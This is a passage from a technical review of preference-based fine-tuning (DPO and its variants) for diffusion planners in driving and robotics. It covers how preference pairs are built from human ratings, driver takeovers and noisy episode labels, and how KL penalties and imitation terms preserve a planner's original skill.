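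Earlier work had raised the labelling problem. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that copying the final label to all steps adds noisy preferences, and trains a separate model to judge intermediate samples. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) calls the assumption a key limitation of the basic approach. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes that the order can change during denoising, and uses a diffusion model to score the noisy samples.

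Ren and colleagues' remedy, TailorPO, generates two samples from the same noisy input at each step. It estimates the clean image that each would lead to, scores the estimates with a reward model, trains on the resulting ranking, and continues from the better sample. On prompts about animals, TailorPO scored higher than D3PO on four of five reward measures (for example, 1.20 against 0.95 on ImageReward) and slightly lower on the fifth. This supports the objection, but because TailorPO changes both the labels and the inputs, the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

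This evidence all comes from images, where early denoising steps determine the layout and later steps add texture. A plan may develop in a similar order, with the choice between passing and waiting settled before the exact clearance, but it has far fewer details to add. The remedy would also suit only some planners. A rule-based driving score could rank the estimated clean trajectories at every step, if the estimates are realistic enough to simulate. Human raters could hardly rank trajectories at every step, and training a model to replace them would bring back the reward model that DPO was meant to remove.

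## Collecting preference pairs

Building a dataset of preference pairs means deciding where the trajectories come from, who or what ranks them, how many pairs to take from each scene, and whether a label covers one action, one plan or a whole episode. Each decision limits what the planner can learn. For instance, if every rejected trajectory leaves the road, the labels contain no information about how much room to give a cyclist.

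### Candidate trajectories

Recorded driving supplies only one trajectory per scene, so the second trajectory in each pair must come from elsewhere. One option is to alter the recording, as *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) does with a ground-robot navigation dataset. It rotates the recorded path clockwise and anticlockwise to make two more, and adds a longer or shorter path towards whichever side an annotator thought the robot should favour. *DriveCritic* (2025) instead pairs human driving with trajectories from a large fixed set.

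The planner can also generate both trajectories in a pair. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) sampled 12 trajectories per scene from a token-based planner and had a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, pick the best. The labels then compare trajectories the planner actually produces. This should suit Diffusion-DPO, whose added-noise approximation is probably least accurate for trajectories the planner would rarely produce. But the preferred trajectory can be no better than the best of the samples, so if all 12 hit a cyclist, the preferred one does too.

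Pairing a human trajectory with one generated by the planner avoids this problem. However, the two may differ in ways nobody meant to label, such as smoothness, and the loss treats every difference as part of the preference.

### Ranking the candidates

A full ranking of three trajectories gives three pairs, and a full ranking of 12 gives 66. Picking only the best of 12 gives 11 pairs, and all 11 labels depend on that one decision. One label is wrong if the judge picks the second-best trajectory, and all 11 are wrong if the judge picks the worst.

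Seneviratne and colleagues had annotators compare all six pairs from each set of four paths and choose the safer or more appropriate one. The 187,920 scenes gave 1,127,520 comparisons. This total seems to include the cases in which an annotator answered "both bad" or "no preference", which the researchers dropped before training. Two of the eight annotators judged each scene. They agreed 79.3% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.72. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 26%, roughly what one would expect with four possible answers. Some disagreements were therefore probably between a preference and no preference, which would make opposite choices rarer than the 79.3% suggests.

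Pairs without a clear preference are worth dropping. *DriveJudge* (2026) describes many pairs in the DriveCritic dataset in which both trajectories were safe and differed only slightly in progress, with one car creeping forwards and the other staying put. If labellers are forced to choose between them, the choice is nearly random. Each pair usually has only one label, so no opposing labels offset that choice, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the planner drives the two probabilities apart. The DriveJudge researchers removed such pairs.

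Extra comparisons may also add less than you would expect from their number. Seneviratne and colleagues trained three non-diffusion navigation policies without DPO, and most of the benefit came from having a better path to imitate. Compared with imitating the recorded path, imitating the path that won the most comparisons cut near-collisions by 49.7%, while training a reward model on all the comparisons and optimising the policies against it cut them by 53.1%.

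Preference labels can also differ in whether they cover a single action, a plan or a whole episode. Labelling single actions shows exactly where a mistake occurred, but few people would label hundreds of actions per episode. A label on a plan compares two short trajectories from the same starting point, as the DPO derivation assumes. Labelling whole episodes takes the least work but doesn't show which actions made one episode better than another.

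### Waymo's rating procedure

Xu and colleagues describe in detail how people rated the plans in Waymo's dataset of rare situations. The ratings are meant for testing planners with RFS, but they are easy to convert into preference pairs. Waymo searched its driving logs with rules and a multimodal language model, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what the search found. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, about 0.03% of the driving remained.

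A rater first watches the whole 20-second clip to work out what is happening and what the car should do. The rater then selects the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible in the camera images, and writes down the reason. The instructions also call for a frame in which the vehicle has already begun to respond, for example by braking. A planner that receives the vehicle's recent motion as input may therefore get a hint of the right answer.

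An existing prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then samples from the groups, typically taking the leftmost, middle and rightmost trajectories. This usually leaves fewer than 12, from which the rater chooses three. At least one must be appropriate driving, and the other two should be different manoeuvres that may be worse. The rater can move back and forth in time to see how each trajectory would interact with the recorded movements of other road users. As in NAVSIM, those road users do not react to the trajectory.

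Each trajectory starts with 10 points, and the rater deducts points for faults of five kinds.

| Criterion | Example of a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | responding late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | hesitating, or an unnecessary lane change | 1 |

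The deductions add up, so a car that reacts late and then brakes unnecessarily hard scores 7. Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults. A trajectory must score at least 6 to count as safe and feasible.

Applied literally, this arithmetic oddly gives a trajectory whose only fault is a near miss the same score as one that brakes unnecessarily and hesitates. Both score 8, well above 6. The extra deductions are for trajectories with several faults, so they would not obviously correct this.

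The best of the three trajectories never scored below 6 and usually scored near the top of the scale. The second and third had a much wider range of scores, and many of the third-ranked ones fell below 6. Xu and colleagues wanted this contrast, which should make the order of most pairs clear. It also means the pairs mostly compare different manoeuvres and contain little about finer choices, such as whether to pass a cyclist at one metre or one and a half. Converting the scores to pairs loses more information, because 10 against 9 and 10 against 3 become the same label. Waymo has released the ratings only for the 479 validation segments, which yield at most 1,437 pairs.

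### Takeovers as labels

When a driver takes control from an automated system, the log records what the planner was doing and what the driver did instead, which provides a label without a separate rating session. *CoReVLA* (2025) describes a simulator in which people wearing virtual-reality headsets take over when they see a hazard. Software then combines the driver's actions with the model's behaviour just before the takeover to create a DPO example. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) extends each intervention to states the planner was likely to reach next. It assumes the human always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, and all its experiments are in simulation.

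**Expert actions paired with current predictions.** Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, replaced the human with PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that reads the positions of all road users directly from the simulator. Their planner, which is not a diffusion model, chooses from 4,096 fixed trajectories and, in a second branch, from a few throttle, brake and steering settings.

PDM-Lite runs alongside the planner without controlling the car. It takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if the two steering commands differ by more than 0.2. The researchers then discard takeovers in which PDM-Lite itself crashed, left the route or got stuck. The planner first imitates the remaining takeovers, mixed with its original training data. Preference training of both branches follows, with PDM-Lite's action as $x^w$ and whatever action the planner currently rates most probable as $x^l$.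 The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\pi_\theta(x^w\mid c)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(x^l\mid c)-\delta\right)+\log\sigma(-\delta),$$

with $\beta$ and the margin $\delta$ both set to 0.1. It is a version of SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference planner. The rejected action changes as the planner changes, so the pairs do not go out of date. Once PDM-Lite's action becomes the planner's first choice, $x^w$ and $x^l$ are the same, the two terms cancel, and the pair has no further effect.

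Liu and colleagues repeated the cycle, collecting between 5,799 and 8,596 new samples each time. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator benchmark with 220 routes, the driving score (which combines route completion and infractions) rose from 61.8 to 71.4. The share of routes completed on time without a violation rose from 25% to 41%. PDM-Lite scores 96.3 and 83% on these two measures. Improvement stopped after the fourth cycle. Average displacement error rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, even as the driving improved. On a separate benchmark of hidden hazards, for which the planner was not trained, the driving score rose from 68.2 to 76.7.

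Another comparison, with smaller overall gains, tested the two training stages separately and together. The planner completed 29.8% of routes with imitation alone, 33.2% with preference training alone, and 34.9% with both. Adding preference labels to imitation therefore led to about 11 more completed routes out of 220. This supports using takeover pairs, although the labels came from an expert with perfect information.

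Even with such an expert, the situation is already dangerous when labelling begins at the takeover. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, argue that starting this late leaves planners with thin safety margins. They also used PDM-Lite, with a planner that generates a short explanation before each action. No expert action exists for the second before a takeover, so they labelled that second with words, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision. After this training and a round of reinforcement learning, average time-to-collision was 11.8% longer than for the baseline planner.

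**Driving before a takeover as a negative example.** Human drivers are less consistent than PDM-Lite. Some take over when the plan was reasonable, and others act too late. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems caused 36% of the takeovers in the raw logs, lane changes 34% and obstacle avoidance 22%. The planner, which is not a diffusion planner either, proposes 32 six-second trajectories and selects one.

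Preference pairs are hard to build from logs of driver takeovers. The car never completed the plan that the driver interrupted, so nobody knows how it would have ended. The recorded path also mixes the planner's driving with the human's. A six-second path that starts one second before a takeover contains one second of the planner's driving and five seconds of human correction. Marking that path as preferred would train the planner to wait for trouble before reacting.

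Ren, Zeng and colleagues therefore use the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover as a negative example, with no preferred partner. They train a separate network to give each candidate trajectory a score $g$. If $x^{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the recorded path and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the alternatives, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{g(x_i)}\right)-g(x^{\mathrm{rec}})\right).$$

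This loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, except that an average over all the alternatives replaces the preferred trajectory. A second loss trains the network to favour the candidate closest to the recorded path. It has full weight for ordinary driving and for human driving after a takeover, but a tenth of that weight in the six seconds before a takeover.

The alternatives include the planner's 32 proposals, three randomly distorted copies of each, and the human correction shifted 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. If the best alternative outscores the recorded path by more than 0.1, it becomes the new imitation target. This replaced 34% of the targets in the six-second window. The planner then learns by ordinary imitation, without DPO.

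The deployed planner passed 70.9% of 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeover logs, in which surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements. Direct imitation of the takeover logs raised the pass rate to 75.3%, and the new method raised it to 81.6%. Direct imitation made the planner slightly worse when other cars cut in, while the new method improved it.

A further test on 591 scenes compared ways of using the takeovers to train the scoring network. The pass rate was 76.3% when training treated the recorded path as the preferred half of a pair, 77.2% without preference labels, and 81.4% with unpaired negatives. This is evidence against pairs built from late human corrections, but the results are also sensitive to other settings. Making five distorted copies of each proposal instead of three lowered the pass rate by almost three points.

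These findings are compatible with TakeAD's. In TakeAD, PDM-Lite intervened according to fixed rules, and its trajectory and control labels started only after it took over. The human labels covered six seconds, including some time before the driver reacted.

### Episode labels and label errors

*RoDiF* tunes diffusion planners for robot arms and directly addresses wrong labels. Vatsa and colleagues match the two episodes in each pair step by step and apply the episode label to every action, so one judgement about 100-step episodes gives 100 labels.

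Many of these labels may be wrong even if the person judged the episodes correctly, for example when a failed episode starts well. If one robot moves faster than the other, step 50 may also pair a push with an approach, and neither action is better in itself. If the person judged the episodes wrongly, that error is copied to all 100 labels.

**The conservative update.** Vatsa and colleagues treat each label as a test that rules out some settings of the network. A setting passes if its implicit reward is higher for the preferred action than for the rejected one. If a setting had to pass every test, one wrong label could exclude the right setting. RoDiF therefore requires it to pass only a share $1-\gamma$ of the tests, where $\gamma$ is an estimate of the share of labels that could be wrong. With three labels and one error, it would keep every setting that passes at least two tests.

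To make this trainable, let $\Delta_i$ be the implicit reward of the preferred action minus that of the rejected action for label $i$. Leaving out a scaling factor close to 1, the loss for $N$ labels is

$$L_{\mathrm{RoDiF}}=-\log\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\Delta_i)-(1-\gamma)N\right).$$

Each $\sigma(\Delta_i)$ measures how well the policy agrees with a label, from near 0 for disagreement to near 1 for agreement. With 1,000 labels and $\gamma=0.3$, the training signal weakens once these values sum to more than 700.

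RoDiF differs from DPO mainly in how much weight it gives a disputed label. At $\Delta_i=-4$, ordinary DPO gives the label a weight of 0.98, close to the maximum. In RoDiF the weight is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta_i)(1-\sigma(\Delta_i))$, which is 0.018 at $\Delta_i=-4$ and 0.25 at $\Delta_i=0$. Every $\Delta_i$ starts at zero, so early training follows the majority of labels, and labels that conflict with the majority then lose their influence. These could include correct labels for unusual situations.

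If at most a share $\gamma$ of the labels are wrong, the right policy provably stays among the acceptable ones. This does not guarantee that training will find it, and a larger $\gamma$ leaves more wrong policies acceptable.

**Corrupted labels.** The experiments used five simulated tasks that could be completed in more than one way, such as by passing obstacles on the left or right. The researchers picked one way as preferred, flipped some of the preference labels at random, and measured how often the tuned policy followed the preferred way.

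| Task | Before tuning | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

On the obstacle task with 30% of labels flipped, SimPO reached only 21%, but it reached only 43% even with correct labels. Two other variants of DPO reached 58% and 71%. Ordinary DPO matched RoDiF with correct labels but fell behind as the share of wrong labels increased. The box-alignment figures mean little in practice, since the robot completed that task in only 8% of attempts with 30% of labels flipped. The aligning and stacking evaluations used 20 attempts each.

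These conditions were easier than real labelling would be. For the obstacle and pushing tasks, the researchers set $\gamma$ using the true error rate, which is unknown for human labels, although a fixed value of 0.45 worked for the other three tasks. They also paired every preferred episode with every rejected one. In the obstacle task, each preferred episode appeared in 20 pairs, so with 30% of labels flipped it was still labelled as preferred in about 14. This pairing cancels random errors, but it would not cancel a bias that raters shared, such as favouring motion that looks smooth on a screen.

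### Comparing the label sources

RoDiF did not use people to rank episodes, and other sources of labels also replace human judgement, with different drawbacks. A task return, the total reward for an episode, is easy to compute but can be uninformative. Vatsa and colleagues mention two attempts that miss a goal and therefore earn the same return, even though one moved towards the goal and the other away from it.

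Rule-based scores are more detailed but can penalise good judgement. The DriveCritic dataset focuses on scenes where EPDMS and people tend to disagree. Human drivers who lose marks for slow progress often have good reason to hold back, and a faster alternative may be aggressive or discourteous. DriveDPO partly allows for this by combining a simulated safety score with similarity to the human path. A vision-language model can use context that no rule covers, but its choices need checking against people's.

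| Label source | What it can express | What it cannot express well | Published uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Courtesy, caution and justified exceptions to rules | Differences too small for raters to agree on | Xu and colleagues and *DriveCritic*, for testing; Seneviratne and colleagues, without DPO; one comparison by Xu, Jerfel and colleagues |
| Takeovers | That someone, or an expert program, chose to intervene, and what they did | What the planner should have done earlier; preferences in scenes without a takeover | People: *CoReVLA*, *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues. Rule-based expert: Liu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues |
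| Task returns | How fully an episode met a measurable goal | Which action was responsible; anything the reward omits | Christiano and colleagues, in experiments with simulated raters |
| Rule-based scores | Collisions, road departures, progress and comfort | Context, and good reasons to break a rule | DriveDPO; Vatsa and colleagues, who sorted episodes by type of behaviour |
| Vision-language models | Context visible in images, for many scenes | Small differences in clearance or speed | Xu, Jerfel and colleagues |

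Six of the systems in the table train a planner directly on preference pairs, using DPO or a closely related method. Only CoReVLA and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* rely mainly on human labels, which both collected in a simulator, while VL-DPO uses human ratings for one comparison. RoDiF is the only one of the six that tunes diffusion planners, and its labels came from sorting episodes by behaviour.

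## Training without losing the original skill

Preference pairs contain little information about how to drive or walk. The planner learned those skills earlier, by imitation, and preference training can damage them. *FDPP* (2025), which tunes robot policies by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human preferences, describes the danger as over-fitting the reward and forgetting the original task. The main decision in training is therefore how far the planner may move from the reference planner. Designers control this with β, extra loss terms, and the choice of pairs.

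### What β limits

In DPO's objective, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference planner. According to *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026), a KL penalty of this kind stabilises training, prevents mode collapse and preserves what the model knew before. However, *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, points out that a strong penalty makes the result depend heavily on the quality of the reference policy. If the reference planner almost never leaves enough room for a cyclist, a planner trained with a high β will almost never do so either.

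In the DPO loss, β works less directly, by determining how soon a pair stops influencing training. A pair has little further effect once the preferred trajectory has a 2-point lead in implicit reward. With β = 2, it reaches that lead when its odds against the rejected trajectory have grown by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1, the odds have to grow by a factor of nearly 500 million. Neither setting directly limits changes to the planner's other trajectories, or stops both trajectories in the pair from becoming less likely.

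### Forward and reverse KL

A KL divergence gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first:

$$\text{reverse: }\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right],\qquad \text{forward: }\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)}\right].$$

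*FlowCPO* (2026) explains that reverse KL averages over samples from the planner being tuned, while forward KL averages over samples from the reference planner.

At the junction where the reference planner yields in 40% of samples and goes first in 60%, tuning the planner to yield 99% of the time gives a reverse KL of 0.86 and a forward KL of 2.09. Forward KL is higher here because the tuned planner almost never goes first, which the reference planner often did. Reverse KL penalises new behaviour more heavily. If the reference planner mounts the kerb once in 10,000 samples and the tuned planner does so in 10%, the reverse KL is 0.60 and the forward KL is 0.10.

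DPO's derivation includes a reverse KL penalty, which on this reasoning should be good at preventing strange trajectories. However, Diffusion-DPO never measures this divergence. It computes its loss only on labelled trajectories, so the planner can shift probability towards trajectories that no pair covers. Measuring reverse KL requires sampling from the planner as it changes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) does this for language models, generating unlabelled outputs for the penalty while keeping the preference pairs fixed. For diffusion policies, *FDPP* uses an upper bound that adds up the divergence at each denoising step.

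Forward KL is easier to apply because its samples come from the reference planner, which already resembles the training data. Replacing those samples with recorded trajectories gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)\approx \text{constant}-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right].$$

The second term is the ordinary imitation loss, so adding a forward KL penalty is nearly the same as continuing to imitate the original data. Either one penalises making good recorded trajectories less likely, which the preference loss alone allows.

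Researchers disagree about which direction of KL divergence is better, partly because they are comparing different distributions. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses reverse KL to keep a control policy close to past behaviour, because forward KL makes a policy try to cover every mode. This is a serious problem for a policy that can represent only one manoeuvre, since it would have to average two manoeuvres to cover both, but a diffusion planner can keep them separate. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) also favours reverse KL, for image models, but uses it to measure the distance to the ideal tuned model, not to the reference model. One could therefore accept that argument and still add an imitation term.

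### Fresh and fixed pairs

Fixed pairs are easy to reuse, and the judge can finish labelling them before training starts. However, as the planner changes, it may stop producing either trajectory in a pair and start making mistakes that nobody has labelled. Fresh pairs sampled from the current planner can expose those mistakes, but they need a judge throughout training, such as TakeAD's rule-based expert. A compromise is to collect one batch of pairs from the planner after imitation learning, which covers its initial mistakes but not any that tuning introduces.

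Training on fresh pairs still needs an anchor such as the imitation term, because the pairs correct only errors the judge can detect, while the anchor also protects behaviour that the judge never compares.

### FKPD: a forward KL penalty

In 2024, *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* introduced FKPD, an early attempt to apply DPO to diffusion policies for robots. Its loss has no reference planner:

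$$L_{\mathrm{FKPD}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\rho\left[e^w_\theta-e^l_\theta+\mu\,\bar e_\theta-b\right]\right)\right].$$

Here $e^w_\theta$ and $e^l_\theta$ are the denoising errors on the preferred and rejected segments, and $\bar e_\theta$ is the average error on the original imitation data. The temperature $\rho$ takes the place of β, $\mu$ sets the strength of the imitation term, and $b$ is a constant. (The published equation has a sigmoid where the text describes a log-sigmoid.)

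The researchers used $\rho=500$ and $b=0$, and the average errors they plot lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.5. At those values the expression in brackets is usually positive and the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the loss is close to $\rho\,(e^w_\theta-e^l_\theta+\mu\bar e_\theta)$. The labelled segments also come from the imitation data, so $\bar e_\theta$ should be about halfway between the average errors on preferred and rejected segments. Substituting this gives, on average,

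$$L\approx\rho\left[\left(1+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\right)e^w_\theta-\left(1-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\right)e^l_\theta\right].$$

With $\mu=1$, the loss pulls towards preferred segments three times as hard as it pushes away from rejected ones. With $\mu=2$, it no longer pushes away from rejected segments, so the method amounts to imitating the preferred ones. The researchers used $\mu=1$ for most of their robot-arm tasks and $\mu=2$ for locomotion.

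The main experiments used six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld simulator. A policy that succeeded about half the time supplied 2,500 episodes per task, which the researchers cut into segments of 64 steps. Another trained agent ranked the segments by estimated regret, so no human labels were needed. One dataset contained every possible pair from 2,500 segments, or about 3.1 million pairs. The other contained 10,000 pairs from 20,000 segments, with each segment used only once.

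Averaged over the six tasks, FKPD succeeded in 70.7% of attempts with the first dataset and 71.3% with the second. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a DPO-like method with a simpler Gaussian policy, reached 66.6% and 67.9%. Learning a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning gave 56.2% and 63.1%, while imitating the preferred segments gave about 51% with both. FKPD was the best method on four of the six tasks with each dataset.

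FKPD's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. The FKPD paper reports that the method beat CPL on five of six simulated locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark, but its table shows four. These runs also used a learned critic to filter out poor actions, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the loss. On two tasks with a dexterous hand, FKPD scored 53 and 57 against CPL's 76 and 75.

**With and without the penalty**

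The most informative experiment started from the imitation-trained policy and compared three losses. The table shows how much each loss changed the success rate (or, for locomotion tasks, the return) from its level before preference training.

| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL (Diffusion-DPO) | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Opening a drawer | +47% | +7% | −74% |
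| Pressing a button | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker2d | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| HalfCheetah | +15% | −45% | −101% |

With no penalty, the policy still learned to rank preferred segments above rejected ones, but its denoising errors increased on both. Diffusion-DPO had the same problem, but less severely. Ranking accuracy can improve while the policy gets worse, so tracking the denoising errors is an easy way to catch the failure.

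This is good evidence that the preference loss needs something alongside it to preserve the original skill. It is weaker evidence against Diffusion-DPO in general, because the researchers do not report trying several values of β for it. The locomotion experiments also compare Diffusion-DPO with a loss that probably does little more than imitate good segments. It is unclear whether the "imitating preferred segments" baseline used a diffusion policy, so the results don't show how much the comparison with rejected segments contributed.

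### A quadruped trained on its own rollouts

Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2024) applied FKPD's loss to a four-legged robot in *Preference Aligned Diffusion Planner for Quadrupedal Locomotion Control*. They first trained diffusion planners to imitate an existing reinforcement-learning controller, using 2,048 episodes for each of three gaits. Each planner produces 64 steps of commands for the robot's 12 joints, and the robot carries out all of them before the planner replans. With these planners, the robot could walk but recovered badly from small disturbances. In one example, a leg lifted slightly late, the delay worsened over the following steps, and the robot fell.

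To collect preference pairs, Yuan and colleagues ran the imitation-trained planner in simulation and drew pairs of segments at random. They labelled these automatically by comparing them with the best of a few expert trajectories. For each state and action in a segment, a program finds the closest state and action in the expert trajectory, at distance $d$, and assigns the value

$$v=e^{-0.5\,d/12},$$

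where 12 is the number of joints. A perfect match is worth 1, a distance of 2.4 is worth 0.90, and a distance of 12 is worth 0.61. The segment with the higher total wins. The method needs no reward for the planner's own segments, but it does use rewards to choose the best expert trajectory.

This label can miss good behaviour. A robot that recovers from a stumble in an unusual way may be far from anything in a smooth expert run, and would then rank below one that stayed close to the expert for longer before falling.

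The next table shows how often the robot stayed upright for all 250 steps of an episode. The last column shows results with labels based on the simulator's true reward instead of distance.

| Gait and target speed | Before tuning | Distance labels | Reward labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, 0.5 m/s | 72.0% | 81.6% | 87.3% |
| Trotting, 0.5 m/s | 58.7% | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Bounding, 0.5 m/s | 60.1% | 70.8% | 72.4% |
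| Pacing, 1.0 m/s | 81.4% | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| Trotting, 1.0 m/s | 66.6% | 84.4% | 89.5% |
| Bounding, 1.0 m/s | 46.6% | 84.3% | 89.2% |

Tuning on distance labels gave most of the improvement that tuning on reward labels did. Speed improved much less. At a target of 1.0 m/s, the planners tuned on distance labels averaged 0.63 to 0.72 m/s, and the bounding planner slowed from 0.78 to 0.72 m/s as it became more stable. Conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement-learning baseline, failed every task. Yuan and colleagues did not compare their method with imitating the better half of the new segments, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from DPO rather than from collecting more varied data.

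The tuned planner also ran on a real Unitree Go1 robot without further training. The robot bounded across rough cement and a smooth PVC floor, and photographs show it trotting and pacing. The paper gives no success rates, number of trials or comparison with the untuned planner, so the test shows that the planner can run on hardware but not that tuning made the real robot more stable.

### TORA: one planner per objective

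Several later systems, including Vatsa and colleagues' RoDiF, went back to a loss with a reference planner. *TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) used this form to let users change their preferences after training. It trains one diffusion planner on all the data as the reference, then fine-tunes a separate copy for each objective, such as speed or saving energy. Each copy trains on the Diffusion-DPO form of the standard DPO loss. (In the published equation, β multiplies only the first of the two log ratios, apparently by mistake.) The pairs are random pieces of recorded trajectories, and the piece with the higher return on an objective is preferred for that objective, so the same pair can have opposite labels for speed and energy.

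At run time the user gives each objective a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to one, and the system adds the planners' noise predictions at each denoising step:

$$\epsilon=\sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_i(x_k,k).$$

A separate network then works out the actions needed to follow the planned states.

The justification comes from DPO's formula for the best planner. For objective $i$, that planner is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. Raising each one to the power $w_i$ and multiplying them gives

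$$\prod_i\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}\right)^{w_i}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i\right),$$

which is the best planner for the weighted sum of rewards. The reference planner appears only once because the weights add up to one, so the combination stays as close to it as a planner tuned directly on the weighted reward would. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to that gradient.

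The result is exact for finished trajectories but not for noisy ones. For example, suppose two planners produce a position with variances of 1 and 4, and the user weights them equally. The combined distribution should have a variance of 1.6, which becomes 1.30 at the noise level where half the original variance remains, but adding the noise predictions at that level corresponds to a variance of 1.43. The size of this error depends on the planners, and Li and colleagues do not measure it.

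**Hypervolume.** To see how well TORA covers the possible trade-offs, Li and colleagues ran it with 501 weight settings on each of four simulated robots. They scored the results by hypervolume, which is the area, measured from zero, of all outcomes that at least one result matches or beats on both objectives. If two runs score (3, 1) and (1, 3) on speed and energy saving, the hypervolume is 5. A third run at (2, 2) would raise it to 6.

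| Method | Ant (×10⁶) | HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | Swimmer (×10⁴) | Walker2d (×10⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 6.21 | 5.71 | 3.17 | 5.16 |
| Decision Transformer, adapted | 5.52 | 5.59 | 2.49 | 0.65 |
| MORvS | 5.52 | 4.19 | 3.19 | 5.10 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.52 | 3.78 | 2.08 | 0.82 |
| Imitation | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.68 | 0.07 |

TORA beats the best baseline by 12% on Ant and by about 2% or less on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but is marginally behind on Swimmer. Li and colleagues also compare it with MODULI, a diffusion planner that receives the weights during training. They show this comparison only as a plot, in which the two methods cover much the same trade-offs, with TORA slightly behind on Ant. This is a good result for TORA, since it was trained without the weights.

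Hypervolume does not measure whether users get the trade-off they ask for. If every weight from 0.2 to 0.8 produced the same gait, and the extremes produced two others, three weights would give the same hypervolume as all 501.

**Safety tasks.** Li and colleagues also tested TORA on a second benchmark, in which simulated balls, cars and drones earn reward for moving and incur costs for leaving a safe region or hitting obstacles. An average cost below 1 counts as safe. TORA met this limit on all six tasks. Among the safe methods, it earned the highest reward on two tasks, tied for the highest on a third and was behind on the other three. It was most clearly behind on a task where a drone flies in a circle, earning 0.16 compared with 0.60 for OASIS, another diffusion method that met the limit on every task.

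However, Li and colleagues chose the weights by trying different combinations in the test environment and keeping the one with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit. The published costs therefore show that a safe setting existed, but not that a user could have identified it beforehand. Doing this search on a real robot would mean running the unsafe settings too.

### DPDP: tuning the step that carries out the plan

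*DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) uses two diffusion models. The planner produces a series of future states, and the executor chooses the action that will take the robot from its current state $s$ to the next planned state $g$. Preference tuning changes only the executor, so it cannot degrade the planner's ability to plan.

An imitation-trained executor favours actions that were common in its training data, even when another action would reach the same state and leave the robot better placed afterwards. An and Zhou therefore use a separate diffusion policy, trained with a critic that estimates long-term return. For each state, they sample the preferred action from this value-trained policy, $p_Q$, and the rejected action from a model of ordinary behaviour, $p_B$. They don't compare the two actions, so the preferred one may even be worse. Across many pairs, however, the actions that $p_Q$ chooses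 more often than $p_B$ are preferred more often than they are rejected.

If $p_I$ is the original executor, which also serves as the reference, the ideal result of training, $\pi^*$, satisfies

$$\log\pi^*(a\mid s,g)=\log p_I(a\mid s,g)+\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log p_Q(a\mid s)-\log p_B(a\mid s)\right]+\text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every action.

Suppose a robot can reach the next planned state by a gentle turn or a sharp one. In its current state, it would take the gentle turn 80% of the time under ordinary behaviour and 50% under the value-trained policy. The gentle turn suits the plan, so the original executor chooses it 90% of the time. The tuned executor would choose it 69% of the time with β = 1 and 82% with β = 2, approaching 90% as β grows.

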